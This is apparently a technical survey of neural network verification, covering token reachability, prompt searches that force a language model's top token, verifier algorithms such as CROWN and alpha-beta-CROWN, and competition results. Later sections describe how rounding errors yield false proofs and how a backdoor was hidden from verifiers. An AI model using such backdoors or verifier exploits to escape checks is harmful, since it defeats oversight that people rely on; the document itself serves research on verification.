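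The English–Russian model produced features as large as 95 in the measurement, so a box from −50 to 50 would exclude some real feature vectors. This doesn't prove that 100 is a safe limit, because other sentences, especially unusual ones, could exceed it. A model that continues from its own incorrect output may also produce features that didn't occur with the reference translations. If a translation model ends in a layer normalisation, as in the original transformer design, that layer's gains and shifts are enough to calculate a guaranteed limit without testing any sentences.

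Even a correct box contains many vectors that the encoder can't produce. For example, it includes points where all 512 features are close to 100 at once, and the measurement gives no evidence that this ever happens. If the exact check finds a class unreachable, these extra vectors don't invalidate the result, because no vector in the box produces that class. But if the check finds a witness, it may be a vector that the encoder can't produce.

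A recorded feature vector, by contrast, comes from a real input, so the network can output the class that scores highest on it. Grivas and colleagues reported only the ranges, but the same run could have listed every token that ranked first, each with a sentence pair as proof.

### Freely chosen inputs and real text

A language model's encoder first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked what a network could produce if someone chose these numbers freely instead of taking them from the model's embedding table.

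They study layers that normalise their input x, apply some continuous function f to the result, and add x back:

g(x) = f(N(x)) + x

where N is the normalisation. Most current language models consist of layers like this. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that such a layer can produce any output y:

1. Normalised vectors have limited length, so f(N(x)) is never longer than some number M.
2. The layer produces y if x = y − f(N(x)).
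3. The right-hand side is never longer than M plus the length of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself.
4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point where it is. That point solves the equation in step 2.

A stack of such layers can also produce any output, so if the embeddings can take any value, the encoder can produce every feature vector that its final normalisation allows. In a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found embeddings from which GPT-2 produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained.

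Real text is far more constrained, because each position must hold an embedding from the table. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't directly apply to ordinary prompts.

A model with a limited context length has a finite number of possible prompts, so its encoder produces a finite number of feature vectors. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes everything between these points as holes. It proves, under assumptions about how the model started training, that adding a vector to the model's internal activations almost surely gives activations that no prompt produces. The theorem doesn't cover rounded weights, but the paper's experiments with a rounded model agreed with it.

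A witness from Braid Reflect probably lies in a hole too, but a real prompt may still produce its class, because the class wins throughout a region and any prompt whose feature vector falls there will do. Gemma 4 E4B has about 69 billion possible two-token prompts, or 262,144 for each token in its vocabulary. If their feature vectors were spread evenly over the winning regions, every token would come first for thousands of prompts. But training makes the encoder favour plausible tokens, and does little to push feature vectors into the region of a token that hardly occurs in the training text.

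### Witnesses from ordinary text

The easiest way to look for real inputs is to run the model on a large amount of text and record the top token at every position. Each record proves that its token is both reachable and producible. For anyone already running the model on text, this takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the logits anyway.

Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings from Pythia 70M using a document in the Pile, a large collection of text, so the model outputs the first token in each ranking for a real input. No one appears to have published a count of the different tokens that rank first over a given amount of text.

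Common tokens should turn up quickly this way, and rare ones slowly, if at all. For each token that doesn't turn up, it is worth running the model once on a prompt that repeats the token several times, since language models tend to continue repetitions.

### Which tokens can a prompt bring about?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for prompts directly. They took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. An automatic search then looked for up to ten tokens to put before the passage so that the model's top choice after it would be the target. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b with three kinds of target:

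- **The token that really came next.** In 5,000 cases with passages of 8 to 32 tokens, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time in all three models.
- **The 75 tokens that the model considered most likely.** For 25 passages, it succeeded at least 85% of the time in every model, and 89% in Falcon-7b.
- **Tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, from most to least likely.** It succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b.

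The third group is the most informative about rare tokens, because the first two consist largely of tokens the model already favoured. Among the successes in this group, a token's original rank was largely unrelated to the length of the prompt needed to produce it. Some of the initially least likely tokens ranked first after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

The 54% of searches that failed don't show that Falcon-7b can't output the target tokens. Each search was limited to a particular passage and at most ten added tokens, and it covered only a tiny share of the possible prompts. One success with any passage proves that the model can output a token, so the share of tokens that some prompt can produce could be much higher than 46%.

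Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prompt can change the output, but only for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. The layer's output at each position is a weighted sum of contributions from the prompt and the passage. If the prompt has k tokens with embeddings of limited length, the size of its contribution can't exceed k times a number that depends on the passage and the layer's weights. When the passage moves the output away from the target by more than this, no prompt of k tokens can correct it.

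The theorem concerns an exact output vector, not which token ranks first, and it doesn't extend to a full model with many layers. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction. Prompts that researchers find give a lower bound on what a model can do, while the theoretical upper bounds apply to self-attention.

### Sampling with a statistical guarantee

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, replaced targeted search with random sampling. They choose a distribution of inputs, draw many from it, and record which of N possible outcomes occur. If the number of samples is at least N and at least

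ln(N/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the results include every outcome that has a probability of p or more.

They applied the method to properties of whole texts, such as length and formality, in conversations of up to five turns. When the first request contained five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could produce every level of formality, within a set tolerance, from at least about 90% of the opening messages. SmolLM3-3B could not, and none of the three models could without the examples. The guarantee applies only to the chosen inputs and scoring method, so different requests might have succeeded.

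The same formula works for single tokens. Gemma 4 E4B has 262,144 tokens, and about 15.5 million random prompts would be enough to find, with 95% confidence, every token that ranks first for at least one prompt in a million. Running that many prompts is manageable, but the search could still miss rarer tokens, and a token that never ranks first under one distribution of prompts may do so under another.

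### Why large models have no practical exact stage

All these searches are one-sided. In principle, a program could get an exact answer by trying every prompt, because the number of prompts is finite. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, which allows about 1.5 × 10^48 prompts of exactly ten tokens. Testing a billion per second would take more than 10^31 years, and real prompts can be far longer. Mishra and colleagues also call exhaustive search intractable because the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length.

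The linear programme avoids this problem for the output layer by replacing an infinite set of feature vectors with a short list of inequalities. The encoder has no such simple description, because each layer makes the set of possible vectors more complicated. Exact verifiers for whole networks can handle these layers, but only in networks much smaller than a large language model. So when a token in a large language model has a witness but no known prompt, it remains undecided whether any prompt can produce it.

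## How do verifiers of whole networks combine cheap and exact stages?

Researchers can't get exact answers about everything a large encoder might produce, but they regularly get exact answers to a narrower question about smaller networks. They choose a region of inputs and a property the output should have, then check whether any input in the region breaks that property. Such an input is called a counterexample. For an image classifier, the region often contains a photograph and every picture that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same.

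The margin of the correct class c over another class i is the logit of c minus the logit of i. The property holds if every margin stays above zero throughout the region.

The question about output layers has the same form, since "class t never comes first" is a property of a single linear layer over a box of feature vectors, and a witness for t is a counterexample. A whole network is harder to verify because it also contains nonlinear operations such as ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, mention a 2017 proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every such network, whereas a linear programme can be solved in polynomial time.

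### What each stage can prove

Verifiers usually divide the work into three stages.

An attack looks for a counterexample. The most common kind, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the region and computes how the margin changes with each input. It takes a small step that lowers the margin, moves any input that has left the region back to the edge, and repeats. As with witnesses, one run of the network is enough to check a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. A verifier therefore can't discard a region just because an attack on it failed, as Li, Song and Li (2026) note in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*.

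An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If this bound is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise the property may still hold, because the true minimum may be higher than the bound.

Branch and bound settles the remaining cases, if time allows. It splits the problem into smaller ones and computes a new, usually tighter bound for each. It stops when it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample.

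In this field, an "incomplete" verifier may fail to prove that no counterexample exists, even when that is true. It never proves that a counterexample does exist. Braid Reflect is the opposite, because it can only prove that a witness exists. Logicians also call Walksat incomplete, although it searches for witnesses, so readers can't tell from the word alone which of a method's answers is a proof.

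The two-stage class search has no equivalent of the incomplete verifier, but it could have one. The earlier inequality for the box also works with all the weight on a single rival i. Class t can't win inside the box if

b_i − b_t ≥ 100 · (sum of the absolute differences between w_t and w_i)

This test would settle the earlier example of two nearly identical tokens whose biases differ by 1.1, without a linear programme. Testing only the rival tokens that scored highest during the failed search would take almost no time. In a layer without biases, the test succeeds only for identical weight vectors.

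### Two neurons that cancel

A tiny network shows what the second and third stages do. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two separate neurons that compute the same thing:

y = 0.3 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x)

The property to verify is that y stays above zero. It holds because the neurons cancel, which makes y always 0.3. There is therefore no counterexample for an attack to find, however long it runs.

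The simplest incomplete method computes an interval of possible values for each neuron and combines the intervals. Each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. If the neurons could vary independently, the lowest possible y would be 0.3 − 1 + 0 = −0.7. This bound is below zero, so the result is "undecided". The bound is loose because the method ignores that both neurons have the same input. In deep networks, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

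**Linear bounds.** CROWN, a widely used method, keeps the connection to the input by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. A lower bound on y needs the upper line for the subtracted neuron and the lower line for the added one:

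y ≥ 0.3 − (0.5x + 0.5) + αx = −0.2 + (α − 0.5)x

The lowest value of the right-hand side between −1 and 1 is −0.2 − |α − 0.5|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.7, which is no better than the interval bound. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to raise the bound. Here the best slope is 0.5, which gives −0.2. No other straight lines do better, so the property is still undecided.

For deeper networks, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out the steps of α-CROWN:

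1. Use the bounds for the earlier layers to find a range for each neuron's input.
2. Replace each ReLU by a line with an adjustable slope.
3. Substitute these lines into the bound, layer by layer, until it depends only on the network's input.
4. Adjust the slopes to make the bound as high as possible.

To minimize the resulting linear function over a box, the program sets each input to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and to its highest if the coefficient is negative. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting them at any time.

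Case splitting finishes the proof by dividing the region at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons output x, so y = 0.3 − x + x = 0.3. For x between −1 and 0, both output zero, and y is again 0.3. The ReLUs are linear within each half, so the bound is exact.

### Choosing what to split

Splitting the input works well when there are few inputs. With six inputs, halving the range of each gives 64 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving them all would give 2^3072 boxes. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers usually split on whether a neuron's input is at least zero or at most zero. Neurons whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero are called stable and need no split. The rest are unstable, and k unstable neurons give at most 2^k cases.

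The choice of neuron matters, even in the two-neuron example. Splitting on the subtracted neuron gives these bounds:

- When it is on, y ≥ 0.3 − x + αx, which is 0.3 for α = 1.
- When it is off, y ≥ 0.3 + αx, which is 0.3 for α = 0.

Both cases are above zero, so one split completes the proof. Splitting on the added neuron doesn't. When it is on, the bound is

y ≥ 0.3 − (0.5x + 0.5) + x = −0.2 + 0.5x

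Over the whole range from −1 to 1, this bound goes down to −0.7. But x can't be negative in this case, so a method called β-CROWN subtracts βx from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. The result is still a valid lower bound when x ≥ 0. With β = 0.5 the bound rises to −0.2, which is not enough. The other case also gives −0.2, so the verifier has to split again or recompute the range of the subtracted neuron's input.

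A failed bound can suggest which neuron to split. At x = 0, the straight lines allow y to be −0.2, but the real network gives 0.3, so this point is a spurious counterexample. The upper line for the subtracted neuron is 0.5 too high there, while the lower line for the added neuron is exact. The whole error comes from the subtracted neuron, so that is the right one to split.

Li and colleagues turn this idea into a splitting rule for deep networks. In their example, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. If the spurious counterexample gives them inputs of 8 and 0, the upper line is too high by 1 for the wide neuron and by 2 for the narrow one. Their rule therefore splits on the narrow neuron, whereas a rule based on width would split on the wide one. They report smaller search trees and shorter running times on image benchmarks.

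A verifier can also try several splits before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates splits two levels deep near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects all later work. One of its scoring rules counts how many other neurons become stable in each of a split's two cases. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilizes five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, because the second case remains almost as hard as before. Adding lookahead to two verifiers, Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN, let them solve up to 57% more instances.

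### The order of the stages

Alpha-beta-CROWN has won the main competition for network verifiers every year since 2021. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it works. It normally proceeds in this order:

1. Run an attack, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Compute linear bounds for the whole region without splitting, and stop if they prove the property.
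3. Run branch and bound until it settles the property or time runs out.

A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of parts at once, because each calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The program discards the parts it proves safe and splits the others. For small networks, it can instead give an integer-programming solver the problem and the ranges α-CROWN has computed for each neuron.

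NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses more stages. Its developers write in the 2026 competition report that it first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs. If it finds no counterexample, it computes a coarse approximation that contains every possible output. It then tries a finer approximation and finally, where possible, computes the output set exactly. The developers adjust the starting method to the size and complexity of the network.

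The order of the two fast stages affects only the running time, since each returns an answer only when it has a proof. Branch and bound then repeats both stages on smaller parts of the problem. For example, the algorithm of Li, Song and Li computes a bound for each part and, if the bound fails, runs the real network on the possible counterexample to check whether it is a true one.

### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

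The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives each program instances made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits are short, for example 20 seconds for a small text classifier and 100 seconds for a larger image classifier.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082 in the regular track. Across 13 of the 16 benchmarks, it left 99 of 2,417 instances unsolved. Of these 99, 71 came from one benchmark of networks that classify images into 100 classes.

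In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for a regular track of 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, refuted 1,182, and gave no correct answer for the other 209, about 6%. It solved every instance in 13 benchmarks, and 77 of the 209 it missed came from a benchmark of small vision transformers. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances in that benchmark, and no program produced a counterexample to any of them. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, placed second overall with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 refutations.

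The report doesn't list how many instances each stage settled, but the results of one entrant, SuperSimple, allow an estimate. SuperSimple runs only the fast stages, an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if they fail. The table compares it with alpha-beta-CROWN on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Instances | Refuted: SuperSimple / alpha-beta-CROWN | Proved: SuperSimple / alpha-beta-CROWN | Unsolved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
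|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 | 28 |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | 60 | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 | 22 |
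| All 24 benchmarks | 3,373 | 1,007 / 1,182 | 544 / 1,982 | 209 |

SuperSimple solved nothing in eight of the benchmarks, possibly because it couldn't handle some of the networks. In the other 16, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,087 and 1,607 for alpha-beta-CROWN. By this estimate, an attack finds more than nine-tenths of the known violations, but linear bounds without splitting find only about a third of the proofs, so branch and bound is needed mostly for properties that are true.

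Linear bounds would account for a larger share on ordinary problems. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers, for example, removed instances that CROWN could prove, which partly explains SuperSimple's score of zero there. SuperSimple's count also excludes 14 wrong answers on another benchmark.

Two benchmarks show how an attack can fail even when counterexamples exist. SoundnessBench contains networks whose designers hid counterexamples from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. The networks in the traffic-sign benchmark use the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. No program proved any of the 45 properties in that benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN still refuted 36 of them, but the program in third place overall refuted only one.

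### Bracketing robust accuracy

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly requires deciding every image, but the fast stages give a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the share of images with a proof of robustness. The upper bound is the share that remains after removing images that the network misclassifies or for which an attack finds a counterexample. The gap between the bounds is the share of undecided images.

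On 180 instances from the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple proved 21 properties and refuted 126, so between 11.7% and 30.0% of the properties are true. Alpha-beta-CROWN narrowed this range only to 13.9% to 29.4%. On the malware benchmark, the fast stages alone put the share between 80.0% and 80.7%, and branch and bound settled the one remaining instance.

A larger test used alpha-beta-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developer had trained to be robust and easy to verify. The time limit was 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images per network. Each upper limit below is the proved share plus the share of timeouts. This assumes that every other image had a counterexample or was already misclassified.

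| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35–32.36% |

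The standard network in the first row has a proved figure almost six percentage points higher than the wide network below it, but it may not be more robust, since the wide network's range contains its entire range. The wide network had 1,433 timeouts against 658, so its lower figure may only mean that it is harder to verify. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs.

Verification timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images (5%) across the six networks. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's author that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this kind of training, because better networks are of little use if nobody can prove they are better.

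### Networks in control systems

Controllers suit exact verification because they often have only a few inputs. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. The first checks of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. Alpha-beta-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

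For systems that change over time, engineers often want to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state. They can do so with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If x is the current state and g(x) the next one, it is enough to prove that

V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0

for every state in the region except the target. The value of V then falls at every step. Both V and the controller inside g can be neural networks, and the verifier treats the whole expression as one larger network. The difference approaches zero near the target, so the tutorial by Li and colleagues allows a small tolerance there.

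One competition benchmark applies this to a controller for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12. Its developers had reported in 2025 that a new way to discard parts of the region cut its total running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half.

In another benchmark, each property must hold over every state the system can be in, not only near a few examples. SuperSimple found all six violations but none of the six proofs, while alpha-beta-CROWN found all twelve. Linear bounds are loose over such a large region, so even a small network needs splitting.

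The text classifiers in safeNLP are also small, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. A separate language model turns each sentence into those 30 numbers. The verifier checks the classifier, but not the language model, on a box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings. A proof covers every sentence whose numbers fall inside the box. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, just as a witness for a token may be a feature vector that no prompt produces.

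### Removing neurons without changing the output

Exact compression shrinks a network without changing its output anywhere in a chosen region. It removes stable neurons, which are ReLUs that are always off or always on in that region. The program can delete those that are always off because they output zero. Those that are always on pass their input through unchanged, so the program can merge their calculations into the next layer.

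In 2021, Serra and colleagues used a fast stage and an exact one to find neurons that are always on or always off. They first ran data through the network. Each input rules out one of the two possibilities for every neuron, so a neuron that was on for some inputs and off for others was no longer a candidate. This eliminated most neurons, and they used an integer programme to check the rest.

An integer programme is a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose that a neuron's input a lies between l and u, and let δ be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Its output z is then the only number that satisfies

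- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ a − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, these inequalities force z to equal a, and when δ = 0, they force z to be zero. To check whether a neuron is always off, the solver maximizes the neuron's input. If the maximum is zero or less, the neuron never turns on. Otherwise, the solver has found a network input that turns it on, and that network input may also rule out other candidates, as counterexamples do in circuit checking.

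If δ may be a fraction, the inequalities allow exactly the values of z between the upper line that CROWN uses and the ReLU. Integer programming solvers start from this linear version and split on the values of δ, so they also use branch and bound. Tighter bounds l and u bring the upper line closer to the ReLU, so alpha-beta-CROWN computes them before calling such a solver.

In the two-neuron example, neither neuron is stable for x between −1 and 1, so this method removes nothing, even though y is constant. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons are always on and the network reduces to y = 0.3.

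Without the exact stage, the program might remove a neuron that stayed off for a million test images but turns on for the next.

The tool ReluSplitter creates harder tests for verifiers by doing the reverse of exact compression. It rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. In the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 120 instances in the ReluSplitter benchmark, 96 of them with proofs, but SuperSimple found only 28 of those 96 proofs. So how hard a function is to verify depends partly on how its network is written. Removing stable neurons doesn't by itself reduce the number of cases.

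### How large a network each stage can handle

Attacking a network takes little more than the calculations used to train it, so attacks work on networks of almost any size. The prompt searches described earlier are attacks in this sense, and they ran on a language model with 40 billion parameters.

Linear bounds need much more memory because the program must store large matrices that relate the output to each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has about 1.07 billion weights. The computation took 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two processors when they split the matrices.

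That division made the bounds looser in deeper networks, because the program had to use intervals for some neurons. With six layers, the bounds were off by as much as 792. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided only the storage of the weights and reassembled each matrix as needed, the bounds stayed identical to those from one processor, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Even when there is enough memory to compute bounds, they can be too loose to prove anything. They tend to get looser as the network gets deeper or the region gets larger.

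Branch and bound requires much more computation because it must compute bounds for many parts of the problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so dividing the weights among processors helps less. The CIFAR-100 networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, roughly indicate the size that verifiers can now handle. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 80% of their instances with a limit of 100 seconds per instance.

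The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but the regions varied widely in size, and in some only one pixel could change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their instances. That benchmark and the CIFAR-100 benchmark exclude many easy cases, so their percentages understate what the program can do on ordinary images.

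The transformers are hard to verify because attention involves more complicated operations than ReLU, including products of values that both depend on the input. This is true even though they have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and use a simpler kind of layer normalisation. A current language model has billions of parameters and dozens of layers, so only attacks are practical for its encoder.

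## How far can an "exact" answer be trusted?

The argument for combining a search with an exact check depends on the check being right about every class. Solvers are sometimes wrong because they round numbers to about 16 digits and accept small violations of the inequalities. Verifiers of whole networks do the same and can also contain programming bugs. Researchers have found several verifiers that "proved" false statements.

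### What a tolerance does to the answer

Gurobi's tightest tolerance is 10^(−9). Grivas sets a minimum radius of 10^(−8) for the largest ball, only ten times that tolerance. "Unreachable" therefore means that the solver found no ball with a radius above 10^(−8) and its centre in the box. A class whose winning region is too small to contain such a ball is labelled unreachable, just like a class with no winning region.

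A tolerance can also make an unreachable class look reachable. The inequality for rival i contains r‖w_i − w_t‖, so a violation of 10^(−9) can add 10^(−9)/‖w_i − w_t‖ to the radius. In the earlier example of two nearly identical tokens, the vectors differ by 0.00002 in each of 512 features, so they are 0.00045 apart. The solver could then report a radius of about 0.000002 for a token that never wins. Computing the logits at the returned point in higher precision would expose the error.

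Solvers also return false "infeasible" verdicts in practice. When Finlayson and colleagues tested their Pythia 70M rankings against the output layer that had produced them, numerical problems sometimes made the solver reject a ranking.

### Reachability with a margin

A more useful question is how far ahead a class can get. Class t is reachable with margin m if some allowed feature vector puts its logit at least m above every other logit. To find the largest margin, the linear programme maximises m subject to the limits of the box and

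(w_i − w_t)·x + m ≤ b_t − b_i for every class i other than t

The earlier examples have these margins in the box from −100 to 100:

| Class | Largest margin | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|
| T | 60 | (20, 100) |
| D with a bias of 0.1 | 0.1 | (0, 0) |
| Third class of the flat triangle | 0.01 | (0, 100) |
| D without a bias | 0 | (0, 0) |

The margin measures how much error the class can withstand in the logits rather than in the features, which the radius covers. A class with margin m is e^m times as probable as the runner-up, so the third class of the flat triangle is always at most about 1% more probable than the runner-up.

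A very small region rarely matters in practice. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so a region only 10^(−8) across may contain no feature vector that the computer can represent. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the spacing in the same range is 0.5. Small regions still matter to anyone who needs a guarantee that a class never wins, because an attacker can search for them.

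### Rechecking a witness on the deployed model

Anyone who rechecks a witness should compute the logits at the precision the deployed model uses. Suppose two tokens have logits of 20.05 and 20.00. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so both logits round to 20 and the tokens tie.

A witness with a large enough lead works on any machine. In floating-point arithmetic, the error in a sum of d products is at most about d·u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. The largest relative error of one operation, u, is 2^(−24) in single precision. With 2,560 features and products whose absolute values add up to 50, the error in each logit is below 0.008, so a lead of 0.016 is safe.

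Rounding can also make a token reachable despite a correct proof that it is unreachable in exact arithmetic. If the two tokens above have identical weight vectors and the second has a bias 0.05 lower, the second can never have the highest logit in exact arithmetic. But when both logits round to 20, a program that breaks ties by position in the vocabulary may output the second token.

### Checking a certificate exactly

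When the solver returns "infeasible", it gives no feature vector to test, so the user has to trust it or ask for a certificate, which is the set of weights λ_i on other classes described earlier. Every number in the output layer is a whole number times a power of two, so a program can convert the layer to fractions without loss, rescale the λ_i to add up to exactly 1, and test the earlier conditions without rounding.

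When the weights come straight from a solver, the weighted average of the vectors usually differs slightly from w_t. For example, rounding D's weights to 0.31 on A, 0.31 on T and 0.38 on B gives an average of (0.48, 0.5), which is 0.02 away from D's vector. Without biases, the rounded weights prove only that D never leads by more than 2 inside the box.

Recomputing the weights of the same classes as fractions removes the miss. For D, the conditions are

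- 3λ_A + λ_T − 2λ_B = 1/2
- λ_T + λ_B/2 = 1/2
- λ_A + λ_T + λ_B = 1

and the only solution is 5/16, 5/16 and 3/8, which passes the check. If a recomputed weight is negative, either the solver chose the wrong classes or t is reachable after all, and an exact linear-programme solver has to continue from there.

For a token of Gemma 4 E4B, this means solving up to 2,561 equations. If the layer's weights can be scaled to 20-bit whole numbers, the solution can contain fractions with about 20,000 digits, so solving the equations requires specialised software.

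Even without exact weights, a miss of 10^(−9) in each of 2,560 features limits t's lead inside the box to 0.000256, so t is at most 0.026% more probable than its strongest rival.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Certificates and witnesses for the original layer may not hold for the rounded one. Finlayson and colleagues report, without giving figures, that lowering the precision of the weights completely changed which full rankings were possible.

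A full ranking of 50,304 tokens fixes the order of 50,303 neighbouring pairs. If the logits span 30 units, neighbours are 0.0006 apart on average, so small changes to the logits reverse many pairs. No other feature vector is likely to restore the original order of them all.

Whether a class can come first is much less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In the earlier random layer with 512 features, a class has a logit of about 171 at its starting point, and the next-highest logit is 29. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each weight by at most 0.4%, which reduces the lead of 142 by little more than 1. Finlayson and colleagues also note that single top tokens can't distinguish one model from another, because in high dimensions nearly every random point is a corner of the hull.

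Tokens with small margins are the exception. Coarse rounding can make two similar weight vectors identical, and then at most one of the two tokens can win. The check should therefore use the deployed model's weights.

### False proofs caused by rounding

Rounding errors have also led complete verifiers of whole networks to certify networks that were not robust. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, which converts the question into an integer programme for Gurobi. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10), then looked for false proofs in three steps:

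1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just proves it robust. Reducing the brightness by less than another ten-millionth makes the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the image closest to another class.
3. Make random pixel changes of at most 0.0000002, and keep those that bring the real network closer to a mistake.

They applied this to 32 images from each dataset, with each of five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found a counterexample to a "proved" property in 82 of 320 cases.

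| How the computer calculates convolutions | Digits (out of 32) | Photographs (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster but has larger rounding errors. The researchers chose images on the edge of robustness, so the 82 cases don't give an error rate for ordinary images, but they show that someone who can choose the inputs can find the errors.

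CROWN, the incomplete method, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds left a safety margin that MIPVerify's exact calculation didn't have. Jia and Rinard then designed a network for which CROWN also gives wrong answers. In exact arithmetic, one of the network's neurons always outputs zero, but rounding can push the output above zero and change the predicted class. They found counterexamples with all five ways of computing convolutions.

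### Networks built to deceive a verifier

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor to a network, a part that can change its answers, and used rounding errors in the verifier's solver to hide it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports results for that network from eight verifier set-ups, three of which, including MIPVerify, missed the backdoor. Szász and colleagues say that only verifiers that use optimisation are vulnerable to this backdoor.

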